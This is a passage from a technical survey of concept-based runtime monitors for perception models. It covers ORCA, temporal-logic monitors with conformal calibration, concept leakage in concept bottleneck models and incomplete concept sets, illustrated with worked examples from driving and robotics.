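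The comparison also involves different classifiers, because ORCA chooses the class as well as checking it. ORCA's accuracy on ImageNet was 63.0%, against 58.4% for CLIP with class names alone. A closer baseline, which averages the same kind of concept phrases for each class and then applies softmax, had an accuracy of 63.2% and an FPR95 of 71.3%. ORCA's counting can therefore account for about two percentage points of the difference in FPR95.

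On CIFAR-10, counting lowered FPR95, which measures false positives at one threshold, by eight points, but it also slightly lowered AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Ties may be part of the reason, since a count out of ten can take only ten values and many right and wrong answers will get the same count.

ORCA can also miss errors because the same CLIP model scores both the class names and the concepts, and it can make the same mistake in both. If the road in the ship picture had made all ten automobile phrases rank highest, the confidence would have been 1.0.

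*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) retested ORCA with another version of CLIP and a harder mix of images, including some that were artificially corrupted or maliciously altered. On ImageNet, ORCA's AUROC was about 0.60, against 0.78 for SuperMentor, a black-box network trained to predict errors. The test favoured SuperMentor because it had been trained on errors caused by the same kinds of corruption and attack, while ORCA had not been trained on any errors.

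Their own monitor passes the 300 most active of 49,152 sparse-autoencoder features to a trained five-layer network, which predicts whether CLIP's answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.81, higher than SuperMentor's, so a monitor that uses such features need not be worse at detecting errors than a black box. But the features are only partly readable. Ma and colleagues inspected the 2,458 with the highest average activation and found that 627, about a quarter, corresponded to a recognisable concept tied to a class. The five-layer network also doesn't produce a simple list of contributions like the one in the hazelnut example.

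### Rules over time

CONVAD and ORCA judge single images, but many safety rules concern a stretch of time, such as keeping a safe distance throughout the last two seconds. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. The concepts are physical quantities that a neural network estimates from images, such as the clearance in front of a vehicle.

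The basic unit is a predicate, a condition with a numerical margin. For example, the margin for "clear of pedestrians" could be the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus a required distance of 1 metre. The condition holds if the margin is zero or more. This margin is called the robustness of the predicate, and rules combine robustness values as follows:

- "A and B" takes the minimum of the two values.
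- "A or B" takes the maximum.
- "Always during the last *K* steps" takes the minimum over those steps.
- "At some point during the last *K* steps" takes the maximum over those steps.

Suppose the front margin over three steps is 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, and the left margin is 0.6, −0.1 and 0.2. "Always clear in front" has a robustness of 0.3, and "always clear on the left" has −0.1. The robustness of both together is min(0.3, −0.1) = −0.1, so the vehicle has broken the rule. A minimum equals one of its inputs, so an engineer can trace the result to one quantity at one moment, here the left clearance at the second step.

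Operators may want to change the rules after the network has been trained, so the network should estimate values that serve many rules. Storing seven quantities for the current step and up to 16 earlier ones takes 7 × 17 = 119 values. Fewer are enough if the operators fix the time windows in advance. Hoxha and colleagues chose five windows. For each quantity and window, the network estimates one value for "always" and one for "at some point", which makes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 values. They call this set the semantic basis, and operators can use it to evaluate any "and/or" combination of the 70 corresponding statements.

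They also proved that no less informative set would suffice if the decoders have the mathematical properties of minimum and maximum. Each of the 70 statements is a rule that an operator might ask about, so any representation that lets the operator evaluate every rule must determine all 70 values.

### Setting an error margin from held-out cases

The network's estimates contain errors, and an overestimated clearance can make a dangerous scene look safe. Conformal calibration uses held-out cases to decide how much to subtract from the estimates. For each held-out episode, the method measures how far the network overestimated each of the 70 values, divides each error by a scale for that value, and keeps the largest result as the episode's score. It then sorts the *n* scores and picks the one with rank

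⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the accepted chance of error and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 calibration episodes and a target of 90%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest score. If the new episode resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the scale is 1 metre. An estimated robustness of 0.8 becomes 0.3, and the monitor certifies the rule as satisfied. An estimate of 0.4 becomes −0.1, and the monitor reports "uncertain", which serves as its alarm.

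One calibration covers every formula because a minimum or maximum never rises when its inputs fall. If all 70 lowered values are at or below the true ones, the robustness computed from them for any formula is also at or below its true value. The margin already allows for the largest of the 70 errors, so the 10% allowance doesn't need to be divided among the formulas.

The published test results come from a narrower version that recalibrates for each formula, using only the stored errors for the values in that formula. This needs no new data and gives a smaller margin, but the 90% guarantee applies only to that formula.

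In a simulated crossroad with a robot and three pedestrians, Hoxha and colleagues compared the semantic basis with a simpler "rolling" monitor, which estimates the seven current values at each step and stores them. These estimates are easier to learn, and the rolling monitor needed a smaller margin for rules covering very short windows. For a rule covering 17 steps, however, its margin has to cover the worst error at any step, and it grew to 2.25, compared with 0.56 for the semantic basis. A baseline that divided the error allowance among all the values involved needed a margin of 6.68.

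The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new episode in among the calibration episodes would not change any probabilities. In practice, the guarantee holds only if the new episode comes from the same mix of places, weather and traffic as the calibration episodes. Each episode counts as one case because neighbouring frames of a drive are too alike to count separately.

### The guarantee on recorded traffic

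Hoxha and colleagues tested both monitors on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. They used 50,000 scenarios for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing, each lasting 8.8 seconds and divided into 88 steps. The monitors received small rendered bird's-eye views instead of camera frames, so the test did not require recognising road users in camera images.

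The bounds held in more than 90% of cases for every rule, as guaranteed. The table shows how useful the resulting certificates were for four rules, each requiring a condition to hold at the current step and the previous four steps. The figures are for the semantic-basis monitor.

| Steps where the rule was true | Steps certified safe | Certificates that were correct | Unsafe steps certified safe |
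|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.2% | 94.3% | 2.0% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 91.4% | 7.4% |
| 96% | 85.0% | 98.5% | 31.9% |
| 100% | 76.8% | 100% | no unsafe steps |

For the rule that was true in 62% of steps, the monitor certified 32.6% of steps, so it left about half of the safe steps uncertified. A car that slowed down at every "uncertain" verdict would often slow down unnecessarily. The rolling monitor certified only 16.3% of steps.

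The last column matters more for safety. Its highest figure is for the rule that was true 96% of the time, so 400 out of 10,000 steps would be unsafe. The monitor would certify 8,500 steps, and 1.5% of those certificates, about 128, would be wrong. It would therefore wrongly certify nearly a third of the unsafe steps.

This result doesn't violate the guarantee, which allows the bound to fail at 10% of moments. Ten per cent of 10,000 steps is 1,000, which is more than the number of unsafe steps, so a monitor could certify every unsafe step as safe and still meet the guarantee. Hoxha and colleagues also report "zero false certifications" for the rule in the bottom row, which combines clearances for a lane change, but that rule was true throughout the test, so the monitor had no hazards to miss.

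A stricter calibration uses the worst moment of each episode instead of a random one, so the bound holds throughout an episode 90% of the time. It produced no false certificates for any rule, but the semantic-basis monitor certified only 52.0% of steps for the 96% rule and 4.3% for the 62% rule. All the monitors tested estimate named quantities, so the results don't show whether a black-box monitor would catch more hazards or raise fewer false alarms.

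### Defining a concept by example images

In this design, adding a new quantity means training the network to estimate it. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid this by defining each predicate with reference images. An existing network converts the references and the current camera image into embeddings, which are vectors that tend to lie close together for similar scenes. The predicate holds if the current embedding *z*<sub>t</sub> is close enough to at least one reference embedding *z*<sub>g</sub>:

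min<sub>g</sub> *d*(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *z*<sub>g</sub>) ≤ ε.

In one example, the reference images show an object that a robot has not yet grasped, and the rule requires the object to stay ungrasped. Over four steps, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold ε is 0.409, so the margins (ε minus each distance) are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth step, when the robot grasps the object, because the minimum margin is then negative.

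A new predicate doesn't need a new detector, but setting its threshold requires recordings labelled to show when the concept is present. One option is to choose the threshold with the best F1 on those recordings. The other is a conformal method, which finds the largest distance among the frames that show the concept in each recording, then picks a threshold from these distances by the same ranking rule as before. With a target of 90%, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of recognising the concept in every frame that shows it in a new recording, provided that recording is exchangeable with the labelled ones.

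This guarantee is still informative when the concept is rare, unlike the one in the Waymo test, because it is calculated only from frames that show the concept. Its value for safety depends on what the predicate describes. A lenient threshold leads to fewer missed hazards if the concept is a hazard, but delays the alarm if the concept is a safe state, such as "not grasped".

Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car. In detecting when the car reached a goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. It made almost no difference in detecting when the car entered the zone around an obstacle. Recall went from 0.94 to 0.92 and precision from 0.69 to 0.70, so about three in ten of these detections were false.

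On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the monitor's average F1 was 0.82 with the best-F1 threshold and 0.79 with the conformal threshold. Two methods that detect unusual embeddings without named concepts scored 0.79 and 0.75. In this test, defining concepts by example therefore reduced detection performance little, if at all. On five recordings of real robots, the monitor's average F1 was 0.81, against 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024. Five recordings are too few for a firm comparison, and current vision-language models are much stronger.

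This flexibility makes the reasons for an alarm less certain. In the driving rules, someone can check a clearance of 0.3 metres with a tape measure, but a distance of 0.403 from a picture labelled "not grasped" has no fixed meaning and may partly reflect the lighting or the position of the arm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret these predicates. They also found that the monitor got the order of events wrong in one of the five real recordings, where different phases of the task had similar embeddings.

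## Concept leakage: when a score carries more than its name says

Averaging, weighting and ranking concept scores make sense only if each score measures the property it is named for and nothing else. With concept leakage, even an accurate score carries other information, which then affects the alarm under the wrong concept's name. The usual accuracy tests can miss this.

### A correct alarm with a false reason

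Suppose a driving monitor scores the concept "blue vehicle ahead". Half of all scenes contain a blue vehicle, half are dangerous, and the vehicle's colour has nothing to do with the danger. The concept network returns one of four scores:

| | Dangerous scene | Safe scene |
|---|---|---|
| Blue vehicle | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| No blue vehicle | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is right in every scene. Its AUROC is 1.0, because every scene with a blue vehicle scores higher than every scene without one. The thresholded answer carries no information about danger, but the raw score is enough to identify every dangerous scene, since 0.9 and 0.3 occur only in those scenes. A small network that receives the raw score can learn to raise the alarm at those two values and not at 0.7 or 0.1. It would catch every hazard with no false alarms, and the stated reason for every alarm would be the vehicle's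 colour.

Correcting the score makes the alarm less accurate. Like CONVAD, many concept bottleneck models replace a corrected score with a percentile of the training scores, usually the 95th for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Here those values are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the alarm goes off at a score of 0.3 in a dangerous scene with no blue vehicle. The operator correctly marks the concept as absent, which changes the score to 0.1 and clears the alarm. The correction is accurate, but the car has lost a justified warning. If operators did this in every scene, the alarm would depend only on colour, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

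Real networks can come close to this extreme. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained a bottleneck model to predict an object's shape from concepts that are only weak clues to shape. Its accuracy was 99.9%, but fell to 24.9% when they forced each score to carry only its own concept.

### Two kinds of leakage

Mutual information makes the definition precise. The entropy *H*(*y*) measures uncertainty about *y*, and is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information between *a* and *y* is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces that uncertainty:

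*I*(*a*; *y*) = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* | *a*).

In the example, the true colour *c* and danger *y* share 0 bits, while the colour score *ĉ* and danger share 1 bit.

Task leakage means that a score is more informative about the final answer than the true concept is (*I*(*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *y*) > *I*(*c*<sub>i</sub>; *y*)). Inter-concept leakage means that a score is more informative about another concept than the true concept is (*I*(*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *c*<sub>j</sub>) > *I*(*c*<sub>i</sub>; *c*<sub>j</sub>)). Legs and heads often appear together, so even an accurate "leg" score carries some information about heads. Only information beyond what the true leg concept carries counts as leakage, for example if the score rises whenever a head is visible, even when the legs are hidden behind a van.

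In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that task leakage was usually more important than inter-concept leakage. Inter-concept leakage can help a model by giving it a backup when one concept is hard to detect. But in a monitor, it means several apparently separate reasons for an alarm may rest on the same evidence.

### How researchers found it

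The first hint came in 2020, when Koh and colleagues corrected the concept scores in their jointly trained X-ray model and its error rose slightly. Two papers from 2021 then described the problem directly, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the image regions that influenced each score and showed that an accurate concept score can depend on features other than those of its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded scores, such as probabilities, let the predictor use information about other concepts or about the final answer.

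Mahinpei and colleagues found that some leakage remained even after the scores were rounded to 0 or 1, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025). A rounded score can leak through its mistakes. For example, if a network wrongly reports a blue vehicle more often in dangerous scenes, those errors carry information about danger.

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues linked leakage to incomplete concept lists. If the true values of the listed concepts do not determine the answer, a network can lower its training error by encoding the missing information in its concept scores. They proposed one model that predicts from rounded concept scores, and another that predicts the concepts one after another so that it can represent how they depend on each other.

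### Why training produces leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the name "bottleneck" is misleading because training rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. In principle, one score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept. Their networks even kept information useless for the task, such as the object's vertical position.

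Parisini and colleagues tested several conditions that increase leakage:

- **Low weight on concept accuracy.** Raising the weight reduced leakage but never removed it, and at very high weights the models often failed to learn the task.
- **Scores with too much room.** Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities when the true concepts were simply present or absent.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
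- **A predictor that is too simple.** When the answer depended on the concepts in a non-linear way, a linear predictor led to more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

In their example of a missing concept, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in the "grade" score. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to grade.

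The last item on the list is a problem for monitors because engineers often choose a linear rule so that people can check it. If the hazard depends on a combination of concepts, such as a pedestrian close to the car and a wet road, joint training may make the individual scores encode that combination. The scores then no longer measure what their names suggest, even though the rule is still easy to read.

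### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure asks whether a model does better than its concepts should allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the surplus accuracy over the best possible predictor that receives the true concepts:

Λ = max(ACC<sub>model</sub> − ACC<sub>true concepts</sub>, 0).

One test of concept leakage used small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so even perfect concept values don't always identify the item. A linear predictor trained on the true concepts reached 60.0% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, which was 31.2 percentage points higher and close to the 92.7% of a black-box network.

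A surplus is strong evidence of leakage, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that there is no leakage. When Kalampalikis and colleagues added three concepts about seasons, the true concepts were enough to identify every class, which raised the ceiling to 100%. No model could then have had a surplus, however much its scores leaked.

A related check uses only concepts that are irrelevant to the answer. The tester trains one predictor on the concepts' true values and another on their predicted scores, then compares the two predictors' F1. The true values cannot help predict the answer, so a higher F1 from the predicted scores indicates leakage. A predictor trained on the blue-vehicle score would reach an F1 of 1.0. This check requires someone to know in advance which concepts are irrelevant.

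Parisini and colleagues measure the leaked information itself. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares the predicted and true versions of each concept:

CTL<sub>i</sub> = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *y*) − *I*(*c*<sub>i</sub>; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

Dividing by *H*(*y*) puts the result between 0 and 1. For the blue-vehicle score it is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

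ICL<sub>ij</sub> = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *ĉ*<sub>j</sub>)/√(*H*(*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>)*H*(*ĉ*<sub>j</sub>)) − *I*(*c*<sub>i</sub>; *c*<sub>j</sub>)/√(*H*(*c*<sub>i</sub>)*H*(*c*<sub>j</sub>))).

Averaging over concepts or pairs gives one figure of each kind for a model.

Accuracy alone is not enough to detect leakage. On pictures of simple 3D scenes, two models got 100% of the concepts and 100% of the final answers right. When the experimenters replaced every score with the true concept value, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second became 67 percentage points less accurate than a predictor trained on true values. The leakage scores distinguished the two models without this replacement. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, which trains an extra network for each pair of concepts, the correlation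 ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older measure also gave clearly positive values for models that could not leak.

Makonnen and colleagues instead ask how much information the predicted scores add about the answer once the true concepts are known.

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*).

Comparing two classifiers gives an estimate of concept leakage. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other from both the true concepts and the scores. If adding the scores lowers the average prediction loss from 0.60 to 0.45, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.15.

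The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a "leg" score also carries information about heads, and "head" is on the list. CTL rises because the leg score reveals more about whether a person is there than the true leg value would. The conditional measure does not rise, because the true head value already supplies the same information. CTL is therefore better for checking whether each reason is true, and the conditional measure is better for checking whether anything outside the list affects the alarm.

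Both require true concept labels, and both are estimates. Makonnen and colleagues validated theirs mainly on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the leakage fell, and were most reliable with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. But a few were negative, even though the true quantity cannot be, so a small value is not a sound basis for deciding whether a monitor is safe to use.

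### A low score without a working bottleneck

A leakage score of zero can also mean that the concepts play no part in the decision. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a test in which models sort drawings of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. They wrote the sorting rule, so they know which concepts matter. The training drawings covered six of ten foot shapes, and the concept list named only those six. The table gives the leakage of four designs, each from a single training run.

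| Model | How it handles concepts | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | One score per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | A vector of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | A probability distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | Measures how well image, concepts and answer fit together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

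The energy-based model appears almost free of leakage because, until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer directly from the image instead of using its concept scores. A monitor built this way could display accurate concepts beside an alarm that a black box produced without using them.

By contrast, the ordinary bottleneck's scores contain some leaked information, but its predictor does not appear to use it. Skirzyński and colleagues checked this by replacing each model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to present or absent. Rounding does not change whether a concept counts as present, so a model that relies only on those judgments should lose no accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck's accuracy did not change. CTL therefore measures what information a score contains, so a separate test is needed to establish what the alarm depends on.

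This test revealed leakage in bottlenecks whose concepts came from automated sources. Their accuracy on the corrected robots fell by 5 to 11 percentage points when their own answers were rounded. Even perfect corrections, which supplied the true concept values, lowered it by 5 to 15 points. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, which may explain part of the loss from rounding.

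The same pattern appeared in a single run on photographs of 25 bird species. The accuracy of a bottleneck with CLIP-scored concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the experimenters corrected every concept, while the accuracy of one trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. Someone choosing between the two by initial accuracy would have picked the model that corrections made less accurate.

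Someone building a monitor can run the rounding test on logged data without concept labels. A large drop is a warning that operators' corrections may delete evidence of danger.

### Remedies and their costs

**Binarised concepts.** Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor leaves little room for hidden information. In the blue-vehicle example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, and the monitor can no longer detect danger. In the clothing test with eight concepts, two designs that use rounded concepts reached 52.3% and 57.7%, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary bottleneck. The drop was smaller where the concepts were more informative about the answer. On bird photographs with about half of the attribute groups available, Almudévar and colleagues measured 75.5% and 73.5% for the same two kinds of design, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary bottleneck.

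Rounding also prevents a monitor from distinguishing an uncertain score of 0.51 from a near-certain 0.99. An alarm rule that uses margins or adds up several weak signs would lose that information.

Parisini and colleagues combined independent training with binarised concepts and found no leakage significantly above zero in any of their tests. Koh and colleagues saw a four-point loss of accuracy on the birds, but they used all 112 attributes. With only 22, Espinosa Zarlenga measured 47.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a model that could also use unnamed information.

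**Information-bottleneck penalties.** Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalises any information in a score beyond its concept. Formally, it minimises *I*(*z*<sub>j</sub>; *x* | *c*<sub>j</sub>), the information that score *z*<sub>j</sub> holds about the input *x* once the true concept is known. For a yes/no concept, under their assumptions, this becomes a squared distance from a fixed target:

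γ Σ<sub>j</sub> (*z*<sub>j</sub> − *t*<sub>j</sub>)²,

where *t*<sub>j</sub> is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. All scenes with a blue vehicle now have the same target, so a score that varies with danger raises the penalty.

The first figure in each table cell is leakage, the share of uncertainty about selected unlisted properties that the scores remove beyond what the true concepts explain. The second figure is accuracy on the final task.

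| Images | No penalty | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
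| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.9% / 90.1% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

On the bird dataset, a medium penalty removed about a quarter of the measured leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty left nearly all of the measured leakage in place. On Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5% with a weak penalty, but the model still got every answer right from concepts that reveal little about the answers. So a low figure doesn't guarantee that little is leaking, because the measure covers only chosen properties, here the colours of the floor and walls, and would miss a score that encoded the answer itself.

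Concept accuracy hardly changed under the penalty; on the birds it fell from 96.3% to 95.8% at the strongest setting. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss in task accuracy should not count against their method, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. That is reasonable if the purpose is a faithful explanation, but a monitor with the same loss would miss hazards that the leaky version caught.

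**Structured reasoning.** Kalampalikis and colleagues let the builder specify in a graph which concepts may affect each other and which may affect each answer. The network then has only those connections. In the clothing test, the output "T-shirt" could depend only on "tops", so information hidden in "shoes" could not reach it.

With this graph, accuracy was 57.1%, just below the 60.0% ceiling, and the surplus was zero. Restricting only the links among concepts left a surplus of 30.3 points, which fell to 7.6 when the model also treated competing concepts as mutually exclusive. Restricting the links from concepts to answers was enough to remove the surplus. The restricted model also predicted the concepts more accurately than the ordinary bottleneck (99.1% compared with 96.7%), which suggests that leakage had been distorting the scores.

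An engineer could use such a graph to stop vehicle colour from affecting a danger alarm. But the graph doesn't prevent leakage along a permitted link. If "pedestrian close" is allowed to affect the alarm, that concept's score could still carry information about the road surface, and the surplus measure would not detect this as long as total accuracy stayed below the ceiling.

### The case for useful leakage

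Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage starts from the fact that much of the accuracy these remedies remove was real. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every property that will matter. A model restricted to such a list will make avoidable errors. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it, and defines a "benign" form that does not interfere with corrections.

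The definition divides the representation of each concept into a part *C̄*<sub>i</sub> that matches the concept and a remainder *R*<sub>i</sub>. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The remainders together contain everything in the input that bears on the answer and is missing from the listed concepts.
- **Localisation:** *I*(*Y*; *C̄*<sub>i</sub> | *R*<sub>i</sub>, *Ĉ*<sub>−i</sub>) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*<sub>i</sub> | *C*<sub>−i</sub>), where −*i* means all concepts except *i*. The matching part contributes what the true concept would contribute.

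A benign version of the blue-vehicle monitor would store colour in one number and danger in another. Marking the blue vehicle as absent would change only the colour number, so the alarm would stay on.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss to training, computed after setting every concept to its true value, so the model has to learn what other information it needs when the concepts are already correct. Minimising this loss provably achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions, but there is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the corrected value is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

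The main demonstration used 200 bird species and only 22 attributes, plus 500 unnamed numbers that the predictor could also use. This model reached 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for independent training. The two had nearly the same concept AUROC (0.937 and 0.939), and correcting concepts also improved the leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and found that the two models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two independently trained models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the independent one.

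The argument about accuracy applies to monitors at least as strongly as to bird classifiers. A monitor with no leakage and an incomplete concept list will miss hazards that are visible in the image, and a missed hazard usually does more harm than a misnamed bird. Benign leakage would also prevent the worst failure in the worked example, where a truthful correction cancels a true alarm.

The argument about explanations is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga holds that partial explanations are still useful, and that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But the predictions of a model without leakage depend only on the listed concepts, so the list does explain them. The list cannot explain the part of the correct answer that the model gets wrong. This distinction matters when an operator receives an alarm, finds every named concept normal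 and has to decide whether to dismiss the alarm. Normal concepts are grounds for doubting the alarm if the model has a strict bottleneck, but with benign leakage the alarm may rest on evidence that the operator cannot see.

Comparing the weights does not settle this, because the five largest can belong to named concepts while hundreds of smaller ones together determine the outcome. The leaky bird model's lead of nearly 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed numbers often determined the outcome.

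Espinosa Zarlenga also sets safety aside and accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks. Whether other networks have the same problem matters little for a monitor. Leaked information can also stop corrections from working on unfamiliar inputs, an effect called leakage poisoning.

Leakage can fill gaps in a concept list for hazards like those in the training data, but the robot test suggests another limit, that it may do much less for new ones. The concept embedding model's vectors contained the shape of feet that were absent from training. A probe trained on robots with those feet could tell whether they were flat or pointed with at least 99% accuracy in all four runs. But probes trained on the familiar feet were right only 30% to 90% of the time on the new ones, and the model itself made little use of the information.

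The defence therefore supports giving a monitor a separate channel for unnamed evidence, so that an operator can see how much an alarm relied on it, rather than hiding that evidence in a score called "blue vehicle", where the operator would take it for a fact about colour.

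## Incomplete concept sets and the hazards they miss

A concept monitor can react to a hazard only if the hazard changes at least one concept score. Without leakage, the monitor misses any hazard that leaves the listed concepts unchanged, however accurate its scores are. Leakage can hide this gap in the concept list.

### What makes a concept set complete

A concept set is complete if the true values of its concepts contain everything that the input reveals about the final answer. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as

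*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0,

where *X* is the input, *Y* is the answer and *C* stands for the true concept values. The left side equals *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*, *X*), which is how much the input still adds for someone who already knows every concept.

Suppose a driving monitor should raise an alarm when a scene is dangerous, meaning that the car ahead indicates without turning or turns without indicating. The car indicates in half of all scenes and, independently, turns in half. If the monitor's concept list contains only "indicator on", knowing its value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the danger. The full image leaves none, so the list lacks 1 bit of information. Adding "car turning" reduces that gap to 0 bits. Neither concept alone carries any information about the danger, so a builder who tested candidate concepts one at a time would reject both.

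Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use an example of this kind to motivate a completeness score. The score compares three accuracies:

η = (*A*<sub>concepts</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>) / (*A*<sub>model</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>).

*A*<sub>concepts</sub> is the best accuracy that the concept scores alone allow, *A*<sub>model</sub> is the accuracy of the full network, and *A*<sub>chance</sub> is the accuracy of random guessing. Yeh and colleagues estimate *A*<sub>concepts</sub> by training a small network to convert the concept scores back into the full network's activations, from which the full network's remaining layers compute the answer. If the concepts give an accuracy of 0.82, the full network 0.90 and guessing 0.50, the score is (0.82 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8, which means the concepts preserve 80% of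 the full network's advantage over guessing. In the indicator example, removing either concept cuts the score from 1 to 0.

The score measures completeness relative to an existing model, so a hazard that the model also misses does not lower it. Leakage can also inflate the score because it is calculated from predicted concept scores instead of true values. The blue-vehicle score from the earlier example could get a perfect completeness score of 1 this way.

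### The ceiling on recall

Suppose a road monitor processes 1,000 unsafe frames, and in 80 of them the danger is a cable hanging across the road, which no concept on its list describes. Even if every concept score is perfect and the alarm rule makes no mistakes on the listed hazards, the monitor catches only the other 920 frames, so its recall is 92%. Better concept training cannot raise this figure, and neither can an operator who checks the scores, because every score is already correct.

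The monitor misses every cable, yet its overall accuracy is still 99.92%. If the full model gets every frame right and guessing gives 50%, the monitor's completeness score is (0.9992 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.998. The score would be 0.92 on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe frames, and 1 on a test set without cables. Measuring recall separately for each kind of hazard would show that the monitor misses cables, but only if the test's designers had thought to include them.

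In practice the ceiling is slightly above 92%, because some cable frames will set off the alarm by coincidence. If cable frames look like safe frames on every listed concept, they are flagged at the false-alarm rate *a*, and recall can be at most 0.92 + 0.08*a*. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, that is 92.1%. To reach 95% by lowering the alarm threshold, the monitor would have to flag at least 37.5% of safe frames. A black-box monitor has no such ceiling if its training data include enough cables.

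Asking a language model for a longer list may narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that bottlenecks with machine-generated concepts still tend to perform worse than black-box networks in their own published evaluations, which implies that the concepts leave out information the images contain. Specialised fields may also need concepts that current models cannot recognise or that are hard to put into words.

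### Residual paths and unnamed reasons

The usual fix for an incomplete concept set is a residual path, an unnamed channel that bypasses the concepts and carries information to the final decision. The predictor computes *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*, *r*), where *ĉ* is the set of concept scores and *r* is a set of numbers that training has not tied to any named property. Some designs place these numbers beside the concept scores, while others run a second predictor on the network's activations and add its output to the concept-based prediction.

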